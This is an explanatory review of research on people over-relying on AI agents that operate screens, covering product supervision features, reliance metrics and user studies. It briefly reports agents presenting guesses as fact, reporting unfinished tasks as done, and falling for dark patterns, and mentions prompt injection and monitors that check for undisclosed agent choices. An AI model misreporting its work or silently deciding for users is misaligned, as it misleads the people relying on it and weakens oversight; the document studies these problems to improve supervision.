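# Over-reliance on AI agents that operate a user's screen: effects on checking, dependence and learning

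## What changes when an AI agent operates the screen instead of giving advice?

A screen-operating agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading a graphical interface and clicking, typing and scrolling in it. Researchers also call these systems GUI (graphical user interface) agents or computer-use agents. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer one that works in a web browser, and OpenAI and Anthropic have extended theirs to desktop programs. The user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language and can often watch it work. Over-reliance means accepting the agent's actions or results when they are wrong. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before these products existed, but the machine now works inside the software that people use for their own errands and jobs.

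### The agent's loop

A user asks an agent for two tickets to the city museum this weekend. The agent starts from a picture of the browser window, finds the search box, types the museum's name and reads the results. The first link may lead to a reseller and the third to the museum's own shop, and the agent clicks one of them. It reads the new page, finds a calendar, clicks Sunday, reads the page again and sets the number of adults to two. A few rounds later it has filled a basket and reached the payment form. By then it has chosen a seller, a day and a price category, none of which the user had specified, and it may have selected a full-price ticket for a student who could have gone in at half price.

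Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of such systems, write the loop compactly:

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is what the agent observes of the interface at step $t$, $m_t$ is what it has kept from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is its next action. The policy $\pi$ maps the first three to the fourth. The observation may be a screenshot, the code behind the page, or the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and fields that screen readers also use. After choosing a step, the agent matches it to a particular button or point on the screen, acts, and checks that the action had the intended effect. This check can confirm that a click on Sunday selected Sunday, but the screen doesn't show whether the user would have preferred Saturday. Unless the goal or memory includes that preference, the agent has to guess or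 ask.

Even the tasks researchers write to test agents have gaps like this. One task in *WebPageBench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, is to buy one economy ticket from Moscow to St. Petersburg, put it in the cart and pay. The benchmark splits the purchase into seven events: departure city, arrival city, date, train, tariff, cart and payment. The prompt doesn't specify a date or train, so the agent has to pick both.

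*AgentHabit* (2026), which compares how agents behave on everyday tasks, sorts the ways an agent can respond to missing information. The agent can ask and wait, or ask and keep working in the meantime. It can go ahead and flag its assumption, or leave out the part that depends on the missing information. It can also go ahead and treat its guess as fact, in which case the user gets no hint that there was anything to decide.

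Users differ on whether they want an agent to guess or to stop and ask. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 20 employees of a large technology company used what looked like a browser agent but was controlled by a researcher in another room. Some participants were happy for the agent to guess when the alternatives led to similar results. Others wanted it to ask, especially while they were still exploring. One worried about landing on one product's page and never noticing that there had been another product. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common either preference is, but the worry is reasonable, because users can correct a wrong choice only if they know there was a choice to make.

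### Advice and action

A chatbot that only gives advice can make the same mistakes, such as recommending the reseller or leaving out the student discount. But its advice has no effect until the user opens the site and acts on it, and the user passes the calendar and the price list on the way to the payment form. An agent's choice stands unless the user steps in. Many of these choices are easy to undo for a while (a Sunday ticket in the basket can be removed before payment), so harm occurs when the agent chooses wrongly and the user lets the choice through.

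Feng and Chen (2026), in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?*, propose a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A Level 1 tool, such as an email program that suggests the rest of a sentence, offers hints but never operates the interface. A Level 2 tool executes single commands, so the user has to break the task into steps. From Level 3, the user supplies only the goal and the agent works out the steps, stopping when it meets something unexpected. At Level 4, human intervention is no longer part of the normal workflow. Feng and Chen give Claude's computer use and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, as examples of Level 4. For over-reliance, the move from Level 2 to Level 3 probably matters most, because the agent starts making decisions such as which seller to choose.

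Using an agent also changes when the user has to trust it. Someone who fills in a form by hand can pause, reflect and change an entry, but someone who hands the form to an agent has to rely on its judgement before the interaction begins, as Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Human-Centered Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy LLM-Powered GUI Agents*. They add that by removing friction, the agent may also remove chances to reflect and catch errors. Their paper is a position paper on privacy and security that uses tax filing as an example and reports no measurements. It also presents the main counterargument, that an agent working step by step through a visible interface gives the user a chance to monitor and intervene that a system working out of sight does not.

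Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study valued visible actions for much the same reason. One said that seeing the agent operate the page gave "a perception that human still have control". The interviews could not show whether that perception was accurate.

### How current products let users supervise

The most direct way to supervise an agent is through a live view, which shows its clicks and typing as they happen. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, Edge users see each step in real time and can take control at any moment. Chrome's equivalent, auto browse, puts a glow around the tab where Gemini is working and lists its steps in a side panel, while the user is free to visit other sites (9to5Google, 2026). ChatGPT can operate desktop programs, a browser inside the ChatGPT app, and the user's own Chrome, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. OpenAI's *Using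 the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the user and ChatGPT can see the same page in the app's browser.

Other arrangements are designed to work without the user watching. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, can carry on after users close their computer or turn off their phone. Users follow its progress in the conversation. On Macs with macOS 15 or later, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude works in background windows by default, so the owner can keep using the machine; a "Full control" setting lets Claude take over the screen. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can operate a Mac even after the screen has locked, if the user has switched this on. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that Codex then covers every display as a security measure, so nobody can watch it work.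 The same guide advises users to stay present for payments, passwords and account settings.

In a watch mode, the agent works only while the user is paying attention. OpenAI had one in ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a mode that required supervision on certain sites, and VentureBeat reported at launch that the agent paused if the user became inactive. OpenAI now recommends the cloud browser instead, which pauses for a sign-in, a question or a confirmation, but not because the user is away. Microsoft's Copilot is closer to watch mode, since it asks the user to monitor the work or take control on higher-risk sites such as banking or email.

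All four companies also make their agents stop before some consequential actions, though the actions differ. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user approves a plan at the start. Gemini then aims to ask again before it sends a message, submits a web form or schedules an event, and it may hand the task back for the user to make a final payment, accept terms of service or create an account. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks in the chat before doing anything binding or hard to reverse, such as making a booking or a payment. Copilot asks for supervision when it buys an item, makes a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases under any setting, so Claude could take the museum visitor as far as the checkout, but the visitor would have to pay. Claude also needs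 explicit permission to delete anything permanently or enter sensitive information.

Several of these stops come near the end of the task. By the time the visitor reaches the buy button and sees a total and perhaps a date, the agent has already passed over the museum's own shop several screens earlier, so approving the payment is not the same as reviewing the choice of seller.

Having the user approve every action would in principle catch more, and Claude in Chrome still has a mode for it. But the newer version of its side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", which uses a classifier, an automatic filter, to review each action and stop any that looks unsafe. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* adds that the classifier compares the action with the user's original request and blocks a mismatch. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, where malicious text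 on a web page is meant to redirect the agent. It seems unlikely to help the student, because two adult tickets match the request. Anthropic recommends that users stay close, or consider returning to manual approval, when money, important files or messages in their name are at stake. It is unclear how much any of these arrangements helps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected them.

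To correct an error during the task, the user can stop the agent or take over the mouse. Chrome has a "Take over task" button and lets the user give the task back afterwards. ChatGPT sends a link to its remote browser on request, but the reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* sometimes found the interface frozen when the agent asked for help. These controls help only if the user has noticed a problem. Google warns that Gemini may add the wrong quantity to a cart or report an unfinished task as done. It calls monitoring the most important protection and holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also holds the user responsible. Microsoft saves Copilot's screenshots for up to 30 days so that users can review the work later. However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three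 user studies that people miss errors when they review a list of an agent's steps.

### Checking, dependence and learning

The visitor has to check the agent's work to catch the wrong ticket. A user shows appropriate reliance by accepting the agent's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The possible errors are accepting wrong work (over-reliance) and redoing correct work by hand (under-reliance), which loses the benefit of having an agent. Counting either error takes some care when the agent acts before the user has formed a view.

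Dependence takes longer to appear, and is a lasting habit of leaving decisions to the agent or an inability to do the task without it. Learning here means learning to use the software, which can be measured by testing what the user can do unaided after, for example, twenty expense reports with the agent.

Checking, dependence and learning can change independently. A bookkeeper who knows an accounting program by heart may stop checking the agent's entries because they have always been correct, but still know how to use the program, at least for a time. A new colleague may compare every entry with its invoice and catch every error without learning which menu produces a credit note. Someone who cannot use a mouse may choose to depend on the agent permanently and still supervise it well. A remedy may also help with only one of the three. A prompt before each payment might improve checking but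 teach nothing about the program. Help that leaves the clicking to the user might teach a good deal, but the user might still follow its suggestions without examining them.

### Older research on supervising machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay mostly about industrial process control. Designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches for rare faults and takes over when one occurs. People are poor at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades when the machine does the daily work, and the operator is likely to have to take over in unusual situations that require more skill than usual.

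Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked well. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a simulated flight task. People missed more failures of an automatic monitoring system when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied, but only if they were also doing other tasks. A user who answers email while a dependable agent shops is in much the same position.

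People can also lose track of a situation because they no longer act in it, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris reported in 1995 that people who had left a navigation decision entirely to an expert system understood the situation less well than people who had decided for themselves, and were slower to recover when the system failed. The loss was smaller when people still took part in the decision. Paying closer attention may not prevent this, because a person can follow someone else's choice closely without working out what the alternatives were. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) draws on both Bainbridge and Endsley and Kiris for a test of whether systems that monitor AI agents can find the consequential choices an agent made without telling the user, and the evidence for each.

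The comparison with plant operators has limits. Operators had skills to lose from training and years of manual practice, but someone who hands an unfamiliar website to an agent on the first visit may never learn to use it. Plants also have alarms, whereas nothing about a museum ticket for the wrong day signals a mistake. This is a silent error, meaning one that gives no warning and leaves a plausible result. The museum visitor does have one advantage over the operator, because they know best which day suits them and need no training to see that the screen shows the wrong one.

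## How can over-reliance be measured when the agent acts first?

Most experiments on over-reliance have used AI that gives advice. A person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps the first answer or switches. Psychologists developed this setup, called the judge-advisor design, to study how people use advice from other people. Researchers record the first answer because someone who ends up with the AI's answer may have relied on it or may have already thought the same.

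Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this design. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person stays:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{wrong first answer, right advice}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{keeps right answer}}{\text{right first answer, wrong advice}}$$

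A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Cases where the first answer and the advice agree don't count towards either measure.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures in an online experiment in which participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Among the 100 people who saw the advice without an explanation, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%. So these participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 28% of the time, and turned down right advice in about 70% of the cases where their own answer was wrong. Neither error could have been detected from accuracy alone, which barely changed (55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after).

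### Why these measures don't fit an acting agent

The museum visitor who asked for two tickets this weekend had not chosen a seller or a day, so there was no first answer to keep or change. A researcher could ask visitors to pick their own tickets before the agent starts, but they would then have done most of the job they wanted to hand over. Having just compared the sellers and dates, they would probably also be better than usual at spotting the agent's mistakes.

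There may be no final answer either, because someone supervising an agent can do nothing, whereas a participant in an advice experiment has to enter an answer. In a log of clicks, a user who checked the date and was happy with it looks the same as one who was answering email. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Twenty of them collected a first answer, and all the definitions of appropriate reliance in the review assume that the human makes the final decision.

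A run also contains many decisions. The visitor might accept the seller, correct the day and never notice the price category. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that the judge-advisor design needs a clean separation between the person's contribution and the AI's, which a long chatbot conversation doesn't offer. Researchers can score each choice separately or score the whole run as right or wrong. Scoring whole runs is simpler, but it treats a ticket for the wrong day the same as one for the wrong day, museum and city.

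A comparison group can supply some of the missing information. For data without a first answer from each person, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the decisions of people who had AI advice with those of people who had none, and divides the actual difference by the largest possible difference. A study of agents could have one group buy the tickets by hand while another supervises the agent. If a fifth of the first group book the wrong day, over-reliance can't explain every wrong booking in the second. The comparison can't show whether a particular visitor would have made the same mistake alone.

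### Supervision as signal detection

Another approach is to treat supervision as a detection task, like a radiologist's search for tumours. Some runs are wrong and some are right, and the user rejects or accepts each one. The hit rate $H$ is the share of wrong runs that the user rejects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of right runs that the user rejects. Signal detection theory turns these into two quantities:

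$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and smaller proportions give negative values. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how well the user tells wrong runs from right ones, and is zero for someone who rejects at random. The criterion, $c$, is how much evidence the user needs before rejecting a run; a positive value means the user is reluctant to reject. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the same formulas to study when language models should act, notes that the formulas assume the evidence varies equally for both kinds of case.

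In an invented example, a user supervises 40 runs, of which 10 are wrong, and rejects 4 of the wrong runs and 3 of the 30 right ones. The user judges 31 runs correctly, an accuracy of 77.5%, only slightly above the 75% that accepting every run would have scored. The user also accepts 60% of the wrong runs. With $H = 0.4$ and $F = 0.1$, $d'$ is about 1.03 and $c$ about 0.77, so the user has some ability to recognise a wrong run but leans towards accepting runs whether they are right or wrong.

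Suppose the same user became more willing to reject, with no change in sensitivity, so that $c$ fell to zero. The table compares the results, rounded to whole runs. In the last column, a needless rejection counts as 1 and a missed error as 3.

| | Wrong runs accepted (of 10) | Right runs rejected (of 30) | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 75% | 30 |
| User in the example, $c \approx 0.77$ | 6 | 3 | 77.5% | 21 |
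| Same sensitivity, $c = 0$ | 3 | 9 | 70% | 18 |

The readier user has the lowest accuracy and the lowest cost. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related puzzle in advice experiments. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, researchers find that most of the loss comes from following it when it was wrong, even though following it more often would seem to have helped. The paper resolves this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it, much as $c$ and $d'$ do here. Its measures still need the human's independent answer.

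The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what they cost. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a framework for testing how well people work with AI, give the standard rule. If correct decisions cost nothing, it reduces to

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \cdot \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a missed error. The user should reject a run once the evidence is $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a wrong run as from a right one, which corresponds to $c = \ln \beta^* / d'$. In the example, right runs are three times as common as wrong ones. If a missed error also costs three times as much as a false alarm, $\beta^*$ is 1 and the best $c$ is zero. If the two cost the same, the best $c$ is about 1.07, and the user in the example is slightly too suspicious.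 Peh and colleagues accordingly describe over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

Researchers have to state which response they count as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting correct advice as a hit. Counting the rejection of incorrect advice instead would leave $d'$ unchanged but reverse the sign of $c$.

Small samples are a bigger problem, because four hits out of ten give a 95% confidence interval for the hit rate of roughly 12% to 74%. In addition, $z$ is infinite for a participant who catches every error or none, so Peh and colleagues add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong runs, and correct false alarms in the same way. Someone who catches four errors out of four then has a hit rate of 90% and a finite $z$, but four errors are still too few for a precise estimate.

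The method also needs a rule for scoring users who say nothing. A study might ask for a verdict at the end of each run, or count a run as accepted once the user lets the payment go through. The second rule is closer to real use, where noticing that a booking is for the wrong day doesn't help much after a non-refundable purchase. It also helps to ask users why they rejected a run, because a user who rejects a bad run over a harmless detail has not found the error.

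### Trust, confidence, time and clicks

Asking users whether they trust an agent is much easier than counting the errors they let through, but it measures an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues stress that reliance is a behaviour. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still take the advice as the best option available. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, had 134 industrial decision-makers use either a dashboard or a chatbot, then asked how willing they would be to rely on it for later decisions. The researchers call this intended reliance and distinguish it from actual reliance. Intended reliance may help predict whether people will use a system again, but it can't show whether they would catch the system's mistakes.

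*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison of several indirect measures of oversight. In the study, 36 programmers supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Oversight counted as effective only if the participant found and fixed the defect. Participants often felt sure of code whose defects they had missed, so confidence was a poor guide. Typing rate and cursor movement did not distinguish effective from ineffective oversight either. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent more of their time not typing than those who did not (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable markers.

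Time spent on the task was a better measure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. However, some of the extra time may have been spent on the repair, and so resulted from finding the defect. Time would probably be a worse measure for a screen-operating agent, because a user can spend ten minutes waiting for a slow website. Counting clicks has a similar weakness, because a user can press "approve" thirty times without reading anything.

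These measures can still help explain a result. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether users open sources or ask follow-up questions, since heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign. An agent study could record whether the visitor opened the calendar before paying, but it would still need to include some wrong dates.

### Recorded runs and planted errors

To count missed errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. They can record an agent at work, establish which runs went wrong, and show the recordings to participants. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did this with Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft. In the last of its three studies, 12 participants each judged eight finished runs, half of them wrong. They were asked to imagine that they had set the tasks and come back to check the results. For each run, they answered "Is this result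 correct?" and rated their confidence.

Recordings give every participant the same evidence, including mistakes an agent really made, and they are safe because nobody buys anything. The main drawback is that participants are judging somebody else's task, so they don't know, for example, which day would suit the person booking a museum visit. The researchers preferred tasks with one right answer, which made scoring possible but removed many of the choices that depend on taste. Tasks that seem to have one right answer can also turn out to have several. In an earlier study in the same paper, participants asked a live agent how much an annual aquarium pass would save, but daily ticket prices varied. The three who noticed wanted different calculations, such as using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

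Asking participants whether a result is correct also prompts them to look for a mistake. Many in the last study used the browser to redo the task themselves, but several wanted a lighter check because they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. The high error rate may also matter. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a run are equally bad, and half the runs are wrong, $\beta^*$ is 1. If one run in twenty were wrong, it would be 19, and a user with the sensitivity in the invented example would do best to accept almost everything. Detection rates from studies like this are therefore probably higher than in ordinary use, at least for errors that don't depend on the user's own wishes.

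Planting errors lets researchers choose how many there are, where they occur and whether anything on the screen reveals them. Peh and colleagues first tried instructing a model to state a falsehood about a test candidate's materials, but it refused, and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied, and base them on types common in machine-written summaries. They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that a candidate can't score well by doubting everything. An agent study could likewise include a run in which the museum's real shop has an odd-looking address.

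The result still depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. In the coding study, participants fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another. A single detection rate therefore reflects the errors as much as the people, and it is risky to compare rates from studies that planted different errors. Some mistakes are also hard to plant convincingly. Researchers can easily change a date in a basket, but to simulate an agent that overlooks the museum's own shop, they need a consistent series of screens in which the shop never appears.

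A study could combine the strengths of both methods by letting participants use an agent for their own errands in a mock shop. Beforehand, participants could answer several questions, including some about their dates and budget, and the agent could then get one of these details wrong. Researchers would then have a known answer against which to judge errors of preference, though the questions might also remind participants what to check.

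After the run, the researcher can close the screen and ask the user which seller, day and price category the agent chose. Peh and colleagues use a similar test, in which candidates answer questions about their finished work with the AI switched off. An answer is right if it describes the work accurately, even when the work is wrong. This separates people who knew what they were accepting from those who did not. Peh and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test.

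### What a test of learning needs

A user can know what the agent just did without having learned to do it. Peh and colleagues draw on an older distinction between effects with a technology, meaning how well people perform while they have it, and effects of it, meaning what remains afterwards. An employee who files twenty flawless expense reports with an agent has shown only how well they perform with it. To measure what remains, the researcher has to take the agent away and ask for another report. This unaided test may or may not show a loss of skill. Peh and colleagues summarise research up to the 1980s, which found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching did not harm pupils' pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade.

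The score means little without a comparison group. An employee who manages the report unaided may have found the program easy or used something like it before. Researchers can account for this by randomly assigning people to use the agent or work by hand, since people who choose an agent may differ from those who don't. Researchers also have to decide whether both groups should complete the same number of reports or work for the same amount of time. The agent group may finish twenty reports in the time the others need for eight, and an employer might reasonably ask what the agent group could have learned in the hours saved. A third group with no practice would show whether working with the agent taught anything.

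The test should also come after a delay, because an immediate one may measure what is still fresh in memory. Experiments cited by Peh and colleagues found that students scored higher on open-book exams than on closed-book exams at first, but there was no difference on a later test. For office software, a delay of a week or more would better match the situation that matters, when the employee needs the program and the agent isn't available.

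Finally, the test should include a new task. Someone can memorise the clicks for a taxi receipt without understanding how the program organises expenses. Asking them to split a hotel bill between two projects, or to correct a report they have already submitted, would show whether they can apply what they learned to other tasks in the program.

Even a good test of learning measures only part of dependence. Testing people without the agent can show whether they are able to work without it. To find out whether they habitually leave decisions to it, researchers would have to follow them for weeks, let them choose whether to use the agent, and record which decisions they still make themselves.

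## What do people notice, and miss, while they watch an agent work?

Few studies have tested what people notice while an agent operates a screen, and all are recent. The most direct one used dark patterns, which are website designs that push or trick visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A typical example is a pre-ticked consent box for data sharing.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

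Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. They first ran six agents on the sites without supervision. Operator, a browser agent OpenAI launched in January 2025, did best. It avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user for confirmation on the other five.

The researchers then recruited 22 adults, 21 of them graduates, and met each one on Zoom for about an hour. Each participant did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. The order varied between participants so that practice and tiredness wouldn't favour either condition. The researchers didn't tell participants beforehand that the study was about manipulation. To supervise, participants watched a recording of Operator, with its plan in one panel and the browser in another. They could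 pause the video. The researchers counted letting it play on as approval and skipping the rest as disagreement.

The table shows how often people avoided each manipulation. It leaves out four designs that Operator and everyone in both conditions avoided: extra steps before a cancellation, an overcrowded settings menu, a countdown timer, and a cancel button worded to make users feel guilty.

| What the site did | Operator alone | People alone | People supervising Operator |
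|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised adverts as search results | Avoided | 70% | 92% |
| Slipped an extra item into the basket | Avoided | 70% | 100% |
| Made the premium plan stand out | Avoided | 91% | 100% |
| Described a product in emotional language | Avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Kept asking for the user's location | Avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Claimed that only two items were left | Avoided | 91% | 100% |
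| Claimed that 300 people had bought the product | Avoided | 100% | 91% |
| Pre-ticked a box agreeing to data sharing | Asked | 33% | 80% |
| Worded a data-sharing box confusingly | Asked | 45% | 82% |
| Made data sharing a condition of subscribing | Asked | 25% | 50% |
| Demanded registration before a comment | Asked | 40% | 25% |
| Buried a data-sharing clause in long terms | Asked | 20% | 33% |

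Averaged over all 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising an agent. The rate rose in ten tasks and fell in two. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, but they include the four tasks with no room to improve. In a university news article, *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, Tran wrongly reports that supervisors fell for the designs "even more often".

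Each percentage is based on only 10 to 12 people, because each participant saw each site in only one condition, and the paper reports no significance tests for this part of the study. The largest gap is for the pre-ticked box, where the percentages correspond to 4 of 12 people working alone and 8 of 10 people supervising an agent. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that difference. It would not be significant after correcting for 16 comparisons, so the general direction of the results is more convincing than any single row.

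### The agent's share of the success

Supervisors averaged 98% on the 11 sites where Operator avoided the trap by itself, but this doesn't show that people spot manipulation better when they watch an agent. A supervisor who let every recording play without intervening would have scored 100%, assuming the recordings matched Operator's earlier runs. In the interviews, the researchers recorded 17 instances in which a supervised task went well even though the pace of the video or the limits of the screen had kept the participant from noticing the design. In one case, a supervisor disagreed with the agent and then went wrong by relying on a popularity claim.

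The five sites where Operator prompted users for confirmation are more informative. On those sites, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time when working alone and 54% of the time when supervising the agent. This is better evidence that supervision helps, but the improvement may have come from the prompt rather than from watching the agent. Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly prompted them to, but otherwise tended to accept its choices without much thought.

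Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't identified. In signal detection terms, this suggests a change in their criterion for stopping rather than in their sensitivity to manipulations. The study can't confirm this because every site contained a manipulation, so there were no harmless runs from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. On three of the sites, abandoning the task was the only way to succeed.

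Supervisors would have more mistakes to catch with a less careful agent. Tang and colleagues also tried four agents built from general-purpose models, and all four left the pre-ticked box ticked. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) tested agents on 700 web tasks with dark patterns. The designs steered agents in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people, and more capable models were more susceptible. The human figure is close to the 28% among Tang and colleagues' participants when they worked alone. With agents like those in *DECEPTICON*, a supervisor who let the agent carry on would do much worse than someone who did the task by hand.

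### Narrowed attention

Tang and colleagues argue that watching an agent has a drawback even when the result is good, because people's attention narrows to the path the agent takes. A supervisor can look at only the product the agent chose, without comparing several as they would have to when shopping alone. Four participants said they had checked only the chosen product and had overlooked manipulative claims about others, and two more had inspected only the browser tab that the agent opened. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site later and decided that the bags might be too small.

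The study didn't track where people looked, and the only measurement behind this explanation comes from a questionnaire that asked participants after each task whether they had seen anything that tried to push or trick them. They answered no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone, a difference of about a dozen answers out of 176 in each condition. Narrowed attention could produce this gap, but so could the recordings, since viewers see less of the site when an agent goes straight to a suitable product.

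*When Interfaces "Act for You"* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 72 people shopped in a mock store with a chat assistant. For some tasks the assistant only recommended products and options. For others it added items to the basket, applied coupons and chose the shipping itself, in full view of the user. Half of the participants saw brief messages from the assistant, while the other half also saw what it was about to do and why.

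The longer messages drew people's eyes to the chat, whose share of their gaze rose by about 5 percentage points when the assistant only made recommendations and by more when it acted. When the assistant acted, people who saw the longer messages also looked back and forth between the chat and the shop's controls an estimated 30% less often, although they looked at the updated basket a third of a second sooner. The paper interprets this as more efficient supervision, but it could also mean that people were accepting the assistant's account of what it had done. The experiment measured gaze, corrections and attitudes but not whether people caught mistakes, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

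### Following the action without knowing the reason

Based on interviews, Tang and colleagues propose two further reasons why supervisors miss things. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the browser, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One asked why it had bought a particular product and guessed that the product was the cheapest. The researchers think this guessing takes attention away from the website. That is plausible, but the questionnaire had no items on mental effort.

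People who use agents for the first time have similar trouble. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) asked 31 people to think aloud while they used Operator and Manus, another commercial agent, to operate websites, create documents and analyse information. The researchers chose simple tasks, and participants generally completed them and were impressed with the agents, but often misjudged what they could do. The agents also produced more messages than people could comfortably follow, and went ahead without first giving users reason to trust them.

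A user may have too much to read and still not learn what they need to make a decision. A museum visitor could scroll through twenty lines about clicks and page loads without learning that the agent chose the reseller because it came first in the search results. One of Tang and colleagues' participants wanted the agent to highlight the important terms on the page instead of showing "a long article" of its thoughts.

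Thinking aloud is a good way to find out where people get confused, but it can't show how many errors a confused user would let through. It may also make people more attentive than they would be at home.

### Errors that look like good work

People can miss a mistake even when it is plainly visible. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people notice when an agent discloses something they would rather keep private. Participants reviewed a finished message rather than watching an agent work on a screen, but this is the largest study of how ordinary users oversee what an agent does on their behalf.

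Each of the 300 participants, all in the United States, received one of six scenarios. In one, the participant's mother asks how work is going. Participants wrote a reply, then read one by an AI agent and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both looked good. The researchers had picked only agent replies that disclosed sensitive details. The reply to the mother disclosed confidential information about the participant's employer. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen. They then pointed out the sensitive details, explained whom each one affected, and asked how harmful sharing them would be.

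The researchers could therefore judge each choice by the participant's own standards. On average, participants' own replies disclosed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. The replies they chose disclosed 55.0% if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's reply, or 38.4% if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues prefer the higher figure because in real use the agent's reply is the default, and someone who thinks it looks good will probably let it be sent.

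Only 85 participants (28.3%) rejected the agent's reply and cited privacy as a reason. That figure slightly understates how well people noticed the leak, because another 80 saw no harm in the details even after the researchers pointed them out. Excluding those 80 and four people who fitted no group, about 39% of the remaining participants noticed the leak in time. A further 38 avoided the leak by luck, because they rejected the reply for other reasons, commonly that it didn't sound like them.

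Sixty-four people accepted the agent's reply and later rated some of its disclosures as harmful. Fifty of them had disclosed nothing harmful in their own replies, so they were capable of discretion. More than half of the 64 praised the agent's reply for its extra detail. That detail included the confidential information, so the error made the reply look better, which makes it harder to catch than an error that only gives no warning.

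Almost two-thirds of participants said they would want to review an agent's message before it went out, but only 15% had raised any concern about privacy before they read the agent's reply. People who review a message for tone and accuracy may not think to ask whether it reveals too much.

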